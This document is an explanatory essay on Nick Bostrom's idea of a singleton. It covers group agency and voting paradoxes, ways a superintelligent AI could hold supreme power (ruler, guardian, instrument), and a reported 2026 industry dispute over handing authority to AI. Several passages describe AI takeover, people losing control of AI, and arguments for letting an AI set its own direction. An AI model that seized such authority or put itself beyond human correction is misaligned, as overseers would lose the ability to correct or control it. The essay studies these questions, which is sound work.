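# Singletons: world orders with a single highest authority, and what would make one permanent

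## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of the world under it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, in papers on the long-term future of humanity. A world government would be the most familiar kind, but a singleton could also be, for example, a machine far more intelligent than people or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. The world has no singleton today, because no authority has the power to overrule all states.

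Bostrom set out the concept most fully in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note based on informal remarks from 2002 and published in a philosophy journal in 2006. He borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member, to describe a world with exactly one agency at the top.

"Agency" is meant broadly here and can refer to a person, a parliament, or a whole population whose members pursue the same ends. It has to be single only "at the highest level", so cities, firms and families can still make their own decisions under a singleton, much as they do within a country, as long as nothing has authority equal to or greater than that of the top agency.

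Bostrom then names two powers that such an agency would have. The first is the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal (such as a coup) or external. A world government that had no rivals but could not stop one from arising would not qualify. The second is the ability to exert effective control over major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples are taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency that levied no taxes could still qualify if it were able to levy them.

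Bostrom's earlier wordings are shorter and show why he wanted the concept. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes an organisation with "only one independent agent" at the highest level. The phrase comes near the end of an argument about evolution. If minds can one day run on computers and copy themselves almost instantly, those that spend some of their resources on play or other unproductive pursuits will lose ground to those that spend everything on growth. A society could tax the growth-focused minds to protect the others, but societies that didn't would eventually outcompete it, so the protection works only if there are no competitors outside the arrangement.

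Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, develops the same argument and defines a singleton as an order with "only one independent decision-making power". He writes that if a local power restrained competition within its borders in a way that made it less productive, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level". The definition requires a single power at the top level because a large alliance that left out one serious competitor would still face the competitive pressure that a singleton is supposed to remove.

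### The domain condition

Whether an agency is a singleton depends partly on who else is within reach. Bostrom writes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach of Earth. Many singletons could still exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

A singleton's domain is the people, territory and resources it controls, and Bostrom's condition is that no independent rival lies within reach of that domain. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton if a settlement on Mars became independent, even if nothing changed on Earth. The settlement would not have to be hostile, because the condition concerns only independence and reach.

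He does not specify the distance or travel time at which "within reach" ends. A colony whose ships needed ten thousand years to get to Earth would be in causal contact with it but hardly a threat to anyone there. This vagueness matters little for the cases most writers have in mind, which concern Earth and its near surroundings over the coming centuries.

### The forms a singleton could take

Bostrom's examples in the 2005 note are deliberately unlike one another:

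- A democratic world republic would be a singleton if no state or movement could defy it.
- A world dictatorship would be one on the same terms, with a single ruler or ruling group in place of an electorate.
- A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans.
- A "transcending upload" is a human mind that someone has transferred to a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent; it would become a singleton by achieving world domination.
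- Converged values could produce a singleton with no ruler, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same goals.
- A self-enforcing moral code could do so too, if it spread to everyone because following it paid and if it directed behaviour closely enough to coordinate the whole of society.

Two of these examples involve superintelligence, which means intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An online outline of Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, defines it in almost those terms. A chess program is not superintelligent, however well it plays, because it excels in only one field.

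Bostrom has since added to the list. The online text of the 2004 paper, which he revised after publication, includes a stable alliance of leading powers. His book *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) adds "an alien overlord", presumably to show that the concept has little to do with human politics.

Bostrom argues that a singleton need not impose uniformity or central command. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and those inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few conditions, such as basic security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, inefficiency and a tendency to micromanage, though some would.

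A singleton need not have any inhabitants. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on an online forum that often discusses AI, points out that a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power. It would still meet the definition, because one agency would remain at the top with nobody left to threaten it.

### What the forms have in common

Bostrom applies one concept to both a parliament and an alien overlord because, he says, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. In such problems, the parties would do better by acting together, but each has reason to act otherwise when deciding alone. An arms race is the usual example. Two rivals might both prefer to spend less on weapons, yet neither dares to stop first. An agency above them both could order them to stop and check that they had. Bostrom thinks that intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently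 in the long run from species without it, and that the difference is large enough to justify a separate term.

By 2014, Bostrom was using the shared property to define a singleton. In *Superintelligence*, he first describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A few pages later, he writes that its "defining characteristic" is the ability to solve every major problem of global coordination, whatever kind of agency it may be. Neither passage mentions taxation, territory or the prevention of threats.

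The two versions will usually classify a world order the same way, because an agency that can suppress every rival and redraw every border can also stop an arms race. But they could differ over a dictator who has crushed all opposition and yet is too badly informed to manage a shared fishery or contain an epidemic. This regime has the two powers that the 2005 version requires, so it is a singleton under that version, but it may not be one under the 2014 version. The 2005 version is easier to apply because it specifies particular powers, while the 2014 version requires a judgement about which coordination problems count as major.

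Other restatements drop still more. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the idea of a "wise singleton" to ask what capabilities would be enough for an agent eventually to take over much of the accessible universe. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, explains "singleton" there as being internally coordinated and having no opponents. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which is a much weaker condition. A humanity that cooperated well by habit might meet it for a time without being able to stop a group that decided to break away, so it would lack the first of the two powers.

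### Good, bad or neutral

Nothing in the definition makes a singleton desirable. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and gives arguments for and against them.

In favour of a singleton, he lists four problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top. One is a dangerous arms race, which is costly even when it does not end in war. Another is a race to colonise space in which the competitors use up resources that could have served everyone. He relies here on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that outcome if there is no singleton. He also wants to avoid the evolutionary path described above, in which competition gradually eliminates what people value.

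The remaining problem is extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. It fits awkwardly on the list because, as Bostrom acknowledges, the winner might form a singleton by doing so. He argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly, so he recommends one kind of singleton as protection against another.

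But a singleton could turn out to be bad. When a state goes bad, other states limit the damage. If a government ruins its economy, competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and foreign technology and ideas arrive. Reformers can point to more successful societies abroad, and in the worst case another state may invade. Under a bad singleton none of these correctives would operate, and a whole civilisation would go bad at once. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might guard against this by deliberately keeping different societies and regions within it, but this requires the singleton to be good already.

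He lists two further disadvantages. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and that burden might or might not exceed the gains from coordination. Trying to create a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if a single nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent one could also have drawbacks and risks in some circumstances.

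In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classes a repressive global regime among existential risks, meaning events that would destroy humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He also describes a singleton as perhaps the only protection against another existential risk, the evolutionary one. On his account, then, knowing that a world order is a singleton is not enough to tell whether it would be an existential catastrophe or prevent one.

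### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2002 Bostrom called this an open question. In the 2005 note he still called it open, but added that in his opinion the hypothesis is "more likely true than not", without giving a specific probability.

His reasons include a long historical trend towards larger units of social organisation and the prospect of technologies that would make central control easier, such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence. He also expects support for a singleton to grow if coordination problems become more pressing, particularly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, for example, were both founded after world wars. However, wider use of cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to establish,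 and people may resist creating one if they see that the drawbacks and risks outweigh the benefits.

The hypothesis includes the word "eventually" but no date, so the survival of many independent states in this century or the next would be only weak evidence against it. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes machines and altered descendants as well as people, so the hypothesis could come true in a world without human beings. It would be false if intelligent life died out before forming a singleton, or spread into space as separate powers that never came under one authority. The hypothesis also sets no minimum duration, so a singleton that fell apart after a century would be enough to make it true.

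### Is a singleton permanent by definition?

Some later summaries describe a singleton as an agency capable of *permanently* preventing threats to its supremacy, but Bostrom's 2005 definition does not include the word "permanently". He discusses duration only at the end of the note, where he makes a separate, tentative suggestion that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". His reason is that better tools for keeping control, such as mind control and surveillance, might allow it to stop internal challenges before they began.

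A difficulty in the note may explain the addition. The definition already gives a singleton the ability to prevent *any* threat, including internal ones. If that means preventing them forever, a singleton would be close to permanent by definition, and Bostrom's closing remark would be redundant, because he would be presenting as a mere possibility something he had already included in the definition. The two passages are consistent if the definition concerns the threats an agency faces at a given time, and keeping that ability as circumstances change is a further achievement.

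His other writings support this reading. In 2002 he imagines a world government that halts technological progress, and says the permanent harm depends on there being a way to keep that government stable against insurrection. In the 2004 paper he writes that a singleton assured of stability would need to have no external competitors and to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. The 2014 book comes closest to linking singletons with permanence. It describes a scenario in which a leading AI project could "parlay its lead into permanent control" by disabling its competitors and establishing a singleton, but it doesn't make permanence part of the definition. The LessWrong entry, which follows the 2005 wording closely, also leaves permanence out.

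If singletons are permanent by definition, a world state that ruled unchallenged for a thousand years and then broke up was never a singleton, and nobody living under it could have known whether it was. The singleton hypothesis also becomes a much stronger claim, because it then predicts an order that never ends. Bostrom's own usage, which doesn't require permanence, is better because it lets people ask first whether a singleton exists and then, as a separate matter of evidence, how long it is likely to last.

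Discussions of how long a singleton could last also rely on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether institutions could be made to last for millions of years, uses this definition throughout. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence because it requires only that machines match people.

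*AGI and Lock-in* uses "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of civilisation, although other writers define it by whether anyone can still make a change. A singleton is an arrangement of power, while lock-in is a narrowing of the range of possible futures, so either can occur without the other. Human extinction would be a lock-in event. If many independent groups left for space in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible, that would also be a lock-in event, and it would lock in a future with no singleton.

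## When do many people or machines count as one decision-maker?

Most of the singletons on Bostrom's list contain many minds, often with conflicting aims, so it is not obvious what makes each one a single agency. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to cover everyone who shares the same values, but he doesn't say what the term excludes.

In a message to an online discussion, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He said that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and had more to do with global efficiency, which would rule out Hanson's wasteful race to colonise space. But efficiency is a poor test of agency, because a world could avoid waste by luck, without anyone deciding anything.

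### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed an influential account of group agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out List's definition of an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. List (2021) includes corporations, courts and states among the groups that can meet this definition. A central bank, for example, forms a view of inflation, has a target for it, and changes interest rates to close the gap. It can do this even if its staff do not care about inflation and the bank itself has no feelings.

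In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) requires an agent to be flexible. A simple robot that stands fallen bottles upright is an agent because it adjusts its movements to each bottle's size, shape and position. A sunflower that follows the sun is not, because it copes with almost no variation in its circumstances. Pettit then imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group settles what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A corporation or a church, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, and these keep working when its personnel change.

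The members of a human group agent must also knowingly play their parts, though Pettit allows that they may do so unwillingly, like workers who take a job to avoid starving. A world dictatorship could therefore be a group agent even if most of the people who ran it obeyed out of fear.

Machines can combine in a similar way. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses a learning system with two parts. An "actor" chooses whatever action a "critic" scores most highly, and the critic's only goal is to predict the reward accurately. Neither part aims to maximise the reward, but the paper proves that in a simple one-step case the pair behaves as one agent that does. This supports Bostrom's claim that a single agency can contain parts with different goals.

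### Three voters and an inconsistent group

A group needs some way to turn its members' judgements into its own, and majority voting can fail to do this. Suppose the three members of a world council must judge P, that someone is building a banned weapon, and Q, that inspectors could stop it. The council will send inspectors only if both are true, so it also votes on "P and Q".

| | P | Q | P and Q |
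|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q", even though each member's views are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described such a case in 1986, in which three judges rule on a breach of contract. Pettit later called the general problem the "discursive dilemma", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

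Other voting rules face a related difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for an agenda like this one, no rule can meet four conditions together:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.
- It treats the members as interchangeable.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgements on that proposition.

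A group can restore consistency by giving up one of these conditions, but each way of doing so has a drawback. The council could vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest. It would then send inspectors even though two of its three members think the conditions for sending them do not hold. This procedure also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Member 2 could vote against Q as well as P, which would defeat Q by two votes to one and prevent the inspectors from being sent.

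If the council voted only on "P and Q", it would not send inspectors. But it would have no view on whether anyone was building the weapon, which it might need to know for its next decision.

A higher threshold would also prevent contradictions. If a proposition needed more than two thirds of the votes, any three successful propositions would share at least one supporter, so the group could accept three contradictory propositions only if that person did too. In a council of three, however, this threshold requires unanimity, and here the members do not all agree on any proposition.

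The council might instead judge the propositions in a fixed order and require later judgements to fit earlier ones. It would send inspectors if it judged P and Q separately first, but not if it started with the combined proposition "P and Q", so whoever set the order could choose the result. Another method is to pick the consistent set of judgements closest overall to the members' own. Here the three members' positions tie, so the council would need a further rule to choose among them.

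A simpler solution is to let one person decide. Pettit takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes the idea that a group can become an agent by authorising a spokesperson whose words determine what the group thinks. A world dictatorship would work this way, and would be as consistent as the dictator.

The problem also disappears if the members' views are similar enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, majority voting will be consistent if the members can line up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. A world government could not count on this, since it would have to include people who disagree about many unrelated things.

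### Does every stable order count?

If a singleton needs neither a ruler nor a common mind, any stable order might count as one. Someone could describe today's rival states as a single agent that wants whatever results from their rivalry. The singleton hypothesis would then already be true, and we could learn nothing about the future from it.

Jørgensen and colleagues treat this problem formally. Anything counts as a rational agent if we suppose that it values all outcomes equally, because then nothing it does can be a mistake. That description fits any behaviour, so it is useless for prediction. They therefore look for "non-trivial" agents, whose behaviour changes with their circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never adjust to anything cannot make up a non-trivial agent. A world that stayed peaceful because everyone followed fixed customs, whatever happened,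 would therefore probably not count as a single agent in this sense.

This requirement is still too weak for a singleton, because almost any large social system responds to something. Judging AI systems carries a similar danger. *Just aware enough* (2026) warns that testing drones one at a time reveals little about what a swarm can do, but that treating every collection of components as one agent may hide important differences.

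A stronger reply is to define the agency by its function. It must be able to detect a global problem, choose a response, and carry it out against resistance. This definition fits Bostrom's view that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and it excludes most stable orders. Rival states can detect an arms race between them, for example, but none has the authority to stop it.

A practical weakness of the functional reply is that abilities are hard to observe. If a world government ignores an epidemic, outsiders may not know whether it was unable to act or did not care. An order that has never met serious opposition may also look stronger than it is. These problems make it harder to tell whether a singleton exists, but they do not make the concept empty, since successful defiance on an important matter would be good evidence that an order was not a singleton.

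Four questions can therefore help to decide whether a proposed singleton really has a single agency at the top:

1. Would it notice a global problem, or a threat to its own position, early enough to act?
2. When its members disagree, can it settle on one response and keep that response consistent with its other decisions?
3. Can it carry out the response even if the strongest party that objects resists?
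4. Could it do the same for a new kind of problem, and after its members had changed?

### A parliament, a culture and a market

A world parliament could pass all four, depending on its rules and on who obeyed it. The second question might be the hardest. One majority could vote to cut emissions, another to keep fuel cheap, and a third to reject every way of cutting emissions that didn't make fuel expensive. A cabinet or a court would have to reconcile these decisions. The parliament wouldn't need to be perfectly consistent, since national legislatures contradict themselves and still govern, but it would need to resolve the contradictions that stopped it from acting. If every bloc had a veto, it would often fail to resolve them. A parliament that could only advise would fail the third question, however good its procedures were.

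Bostrom's example of converged values is harder to classify. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, discussed at the online philosophy conference Minds Online, people in a park think it is about to rain and all run under a gazebo. They have the same belief and the same desire, but talking about what "the people in the park" did may only summarise what each person did. A civilisation whose members share the same values could be like this. Its members might also disagree about facts, as the three council members did, and so fail to agree on what to do.

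Some values would also cause conflict if everyone held them. If each person's highest goal were their own power, for example, sharing that value would make cooperation harder. Bostrom's example works only if the shared goals concern the world as a whole, such as reducing everyone's suffering.

His view is more plausible with goals of that kind. Very capable agents who wanted the same outcome, as copies of one AI system might, would have no reason to mislead one another about the evidence, and they could adopt whatever decision procedure served their goal best. They would also need to respond if someone with different values appeared. Converged values are therefore better seen as a reason to expect a single agency to form than as an agency in themselves.

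A market order has a weaker claim to count as a single decision-maker. When something is scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, but nobody has chosen that response for the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between a group's emergent capabilities and its goals. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and a market can produce things that none of its participants could make alone, but this is not enough to show that the market has goals of its own.

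*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that a market may have no single utility function, or scale that ranks all outcomes, even if outsiders cannot drain it of resources through a series of trades. In its example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms, which exist in equal numbers. Alice spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers, and Bob spends two thirds of his on mushrooms. If Alice owns four fifths of the wealth, a pepper costs one and a half mushrooms. If Bob owns four fifths, a pepper costs two thirds of a mushroom. The total stock of goods is the same in both cases, so the market's valuation depends on who holds the wealth.

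*Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) concludes that the combined behaviour of several traders on an automated exchange, where a formula sets the terms of trade, need not match what any single utility function would produce. Lacking a single utility function would not by itself disqualify a market order from counting as one decision-maker, because a parliament may lack one too. The more serious problem is that a market cannot choose or impose a response to harms that nobody pays to prevent, such as an arms race. If some authority enforced the market's rules worldwide and could change them when necessary, that authority would be the candidate for a singleton.

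### A matter of degree

A group can be partly an agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way to measure how much. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefited from some pollution by their own country but suffered from the world total, and each country set its pollution level by a voting rule. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent, and compared the errors with those from assuming that pollution would stay the same.

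Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges voters for the costs that their votes impose on others, the single-agent model reduced the error by 95.0%. It reduced the error by 88.6% when the median voter's choice prevailed, but did 9.3% worse than the simple baseline when a random citizen decided. The simulation was intended as a proof of concept, so these figures are weak evidence about real countries. It still illustrates how a world of well-coordinated groups can lack coordination at the top, because each simulated country chose its pollution in response to the others and nobody chose the total.

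An order could also pass the four questions on some issues and fail them on others. An alliance might be able to stop anyone from building nuclear weapons but be too divided to protect fisheries. This alliance could easily count as a singleton under the looser definition on the EA Forum. Bostrom's 2005 definition leaves some room for degrees of "effective control" over "major features", but it requires the ability to prevent *any* threat.

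It therefore seems best to ask the four questions issue by issue and give most weight to security. An alliance that could disarm any opponent could probably also enforce fishing quotas its members agreed on, but managing the world's fisheries well would not give an authority comparable power to stop a state from arming against it.

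## How could a superintelligent AI be a singleton?

A superintelligent AI could be a single decision-maker more easily than a parliament could, because it would not need a vote. But even if nobody could resist the AI, people might still give it orders or write the rules it enforced. The three arrangements below differ most in who could change course if things went badly.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who could change course |
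|---|---|---|
| AI ruler | Holds final authority over everyone | Only the AI |
| AI guardian | Enforces a constitution that people wrote | Those with the power to amend the constitution, as long as the AI complies |
| AI instrument | Carries out the orders of human rulers | The rulers, or anyone able to replace them |

The writer Scott Alexander has defended a form of AI rule. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was aligned, meaning that it had the aims they wanted. People would then make one large decision, whether to hand over power. Afterwards they could ask the AI to act differently, but would have no recourse if it refused. Teslo opposes the idea and doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. This doubt matters most for an AI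 ruler, because people could not correct a mistake later.

An online essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, describes an AI guardian ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence). Leading powers such as the United States and China would agree on a list of duties, centred on keeping the peace, and build a superintelligence to carry them out. Amending the list or retiring the AI later would require the agreement of all the world's major powers. The essay recommends not naming those powers in the rules, since the United States and China might matter much less in a hundred years.

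People would keep more control under this arrangement than under an AI ruler, but a single power could block a change that all the others wanted. The AI would probably be stronger than all of them together, so they could retire it only if it was willing to go. The essay suggests that a panel of people could interpret vague rules, or that the AI could simulate a panel and follow whatever it predicted the panel would agree on. But an AI that decided the limits of its own power this way would be close to a ruler.

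If a superintelligent AI follows people's orders, the singleton is, strictly speaking, the person or group giving them, and the AI does the work of their police force and civil service. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters assume that the operators can keep the AI under control. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how powerful the AI would be, but expect people to lose control of it. The same AI could therefore lead to a human dictatorship if it obeyed its operators, or become the ruler itself if it didn't.

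*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had already raised the first danger in a 2017 memo quoted in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). They urged Elon Musk against a company structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to".

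Human rulers with such an AI could change course at will, but their subjects might find it harder to force a change than under past dictatorships. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, but obedient AI systems could replace these people. Quarrels within the ruling group might still matter, since Amadori and colleagues think it is unclear whether a state that won a race to superintelligence could stay internally stable.

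Rulers might also lose control without a rebellion by the AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). A ruler who didn't understand these fields could still reject the AI's advice, but would have little basis for doing so. The AI would then decide most questions without formal authority.

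### An enforcer that people hardly notice

An AI with this much power could be what Bostrom calls a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, without running people's lives.

The night-watchman essay illustrates how a superintelligent AI could be a singleton. Its name comes from a kind of minimal state, popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that only protects people's rights and keeps its monopoly on force. In one example, the AI sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and warns that the invasion will fail. If Russia invades anyway, the AI destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. National governments still handle ordinary crimes, including individual murders.

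People may find an AI singleton hard to picture if they imagine any world authority as a larger version of the bureaucracies they know. Bostrom warns against that assumption but doesn't explain why an AI would differ. One possible reason is that human bureaucracies apply uniform rules partly because officials have no time to study every case and their superiors cannot watch every official, while a superintelligence might be able to do both.

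The tendency of bureaucracies to expand their own powers is harder to dismiss, because even a modest task may require a great deal of authority. The night watchman's central duty is to prevent invasions and mass killing. To remain able to do so, it must also block or inspect any project that might create a rival superintelligence. The essay also assigns it to stop premature claims to outer space, prevent permanent AI-enforced dictatorship, and police extortion in negotiations between countries. With these duties, the AI would be judging a large part of international politics. It would also have to watch closely enough to catch someone making a biological weapon, so people who rarely noticed it might have less privacy than they realised.

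Even a simple ban on war would affect ordinary bargaining. A commenter on the essay points out that countries today negotiate with war as a last resort. If the AI bans war, its rules help determine what each country is left with when talks fail. On Earth, existing property rights could settle this. But most of outer space has no owner, so the AI's designers might have to decide in advance who would benefit from a deadlock.

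### Would copies of an AI act as one?

A superintelligent singleton might run as millions of copies at once, each with its own task. The copies would form a single agency only if they kept working towards the same goals.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives reasons to think that copies could do this far better than people. He writes about whole brain emulations, software models of human brains that are accurate enough to do the same work. A group of related emulations is a "superorganism" if each is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the idea to intelligent software in general.

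A group whose members accepted deletion could work in ways other groups could not. An emulation could save its state when rested and alert, and a fresh copy of that state could do each short task and then be deleted. Shulman suggests this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

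Many people would refuse to live like this, but Shulman thinks some would agree. Some share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which a copy could provide. For them, being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. He notes that the question concerned only a person's successors, not other copies living at the same time.

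Other emulations might value their own survival and still accept deletion if other copies carried on their projects, as a soldier may accept death for a country. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future would have a reason to build a loyal group. If emulation A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other.

Shared aims would make coordination easier, since people spend a great deal on contracts, courts and supervision because they cannot be sure of one another's motives. A superorganism could test one emulation exhaustively and then fill an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of it, replacing each copy before its loyalties could change. Shulman imagines that there might be one such copy for every other resident, to watch them. The copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent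 dictatorship, so the technique would be as useful to a tyrant as to an AI guardian.

War could also be more tempting to a superorganism of emulations. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers from saved copies and might regard the losses as routine. Shulman concludes that emulations would make a singleton easier to form, which he thinks raises the risk of a singleton with bad values but lowers the risk of unrestrained competition without one.

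The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that shared values take more resources to maintain and achieve less than Shulman supposes. Values are usually much more unified within a single brain or a small team than across a species or a nation. Hanson argues that when the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Relying on short-lived copies of one mind would avoid this problem, but copies that had learned different tasks might be impossible to merge. The group would then have to use an all-purpose mind that did each task worse than a specialist, and the group would innovate less.

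Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains. An emulation could agree, before it was created, to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by copies of other minds, and applying the same rules among copies of one mind would take little extra effort. He grants that workers copied from the same trained mind would coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason for this to lead to coordination across a whole civilisation.

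Hanson's point about scale seriously weakens the case that copying alone would produce a singleton, since a very efficient group of copies may still be only one competitor among many. But his evidence comes from organisms and human organisations, which could never reset their members to a tested state. His alternative also needs someone to enforce the contracts, and an authority that could do so everywhere, against any resistance, might itself be a singleton. Neither writer offers experiments on copies. A good test would be to have copies of one AI system work for a long time on different tasks with different information, then check whether they still pursued the same aims.

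### Many AI systems and no singleton

Advanced AI might not produce a single agency. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI could take the form of many specialised services, such as one that designs drugs and another that writes software, none of which has goals for the world as a whole. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI: 'Handoverism'*, similarly pictures billions of AIs working for eight billion people, instead of one or two running everything. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to defeat all rivals.

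A singleton could be made up of many programs. A billion specialised services would belong to one singleton if a single authority could redirect or switch off all of them. But two equally powerful AIs with conflicting goals would not form a singleton, even if they ran everything between them. In one variant of the night-watchman proposal, a Chinese AI oversees the United States and its allies while an American AI oversees everyone else. The essay leaves open how the two would settle a disagreement, for example over an invasion of Taiwan. Without some way to do so, neither the two AIs together nor either one alone would be a single highest authority.

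A divided world also might not stay divided. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can keep control by monitoring AI systems, and that aligned AIs can stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from endangering the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes this proposal but thinks that every such plan is either unstable or worse than handing over control, unless people refrain from building superintelligence. Barak's plan could itself lead to a singleton, because the ability to suppress every dangerous rival is much of what a singleton needs. The plan would avoid creating one only if the aligned AIs answered to several independent groups.

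### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 leading AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would increasingly control governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. Ball published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

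In an Axios article of 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They said some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also included earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", although he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

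The main parties stated their positions as follows:

- Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.
- Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reports. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, adds that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.
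- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. On 30 November he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
- Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.
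- Musk expected people to become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, although he has backed technology that would connect human brains to computers.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, but one observer's estimate is weak evidence.

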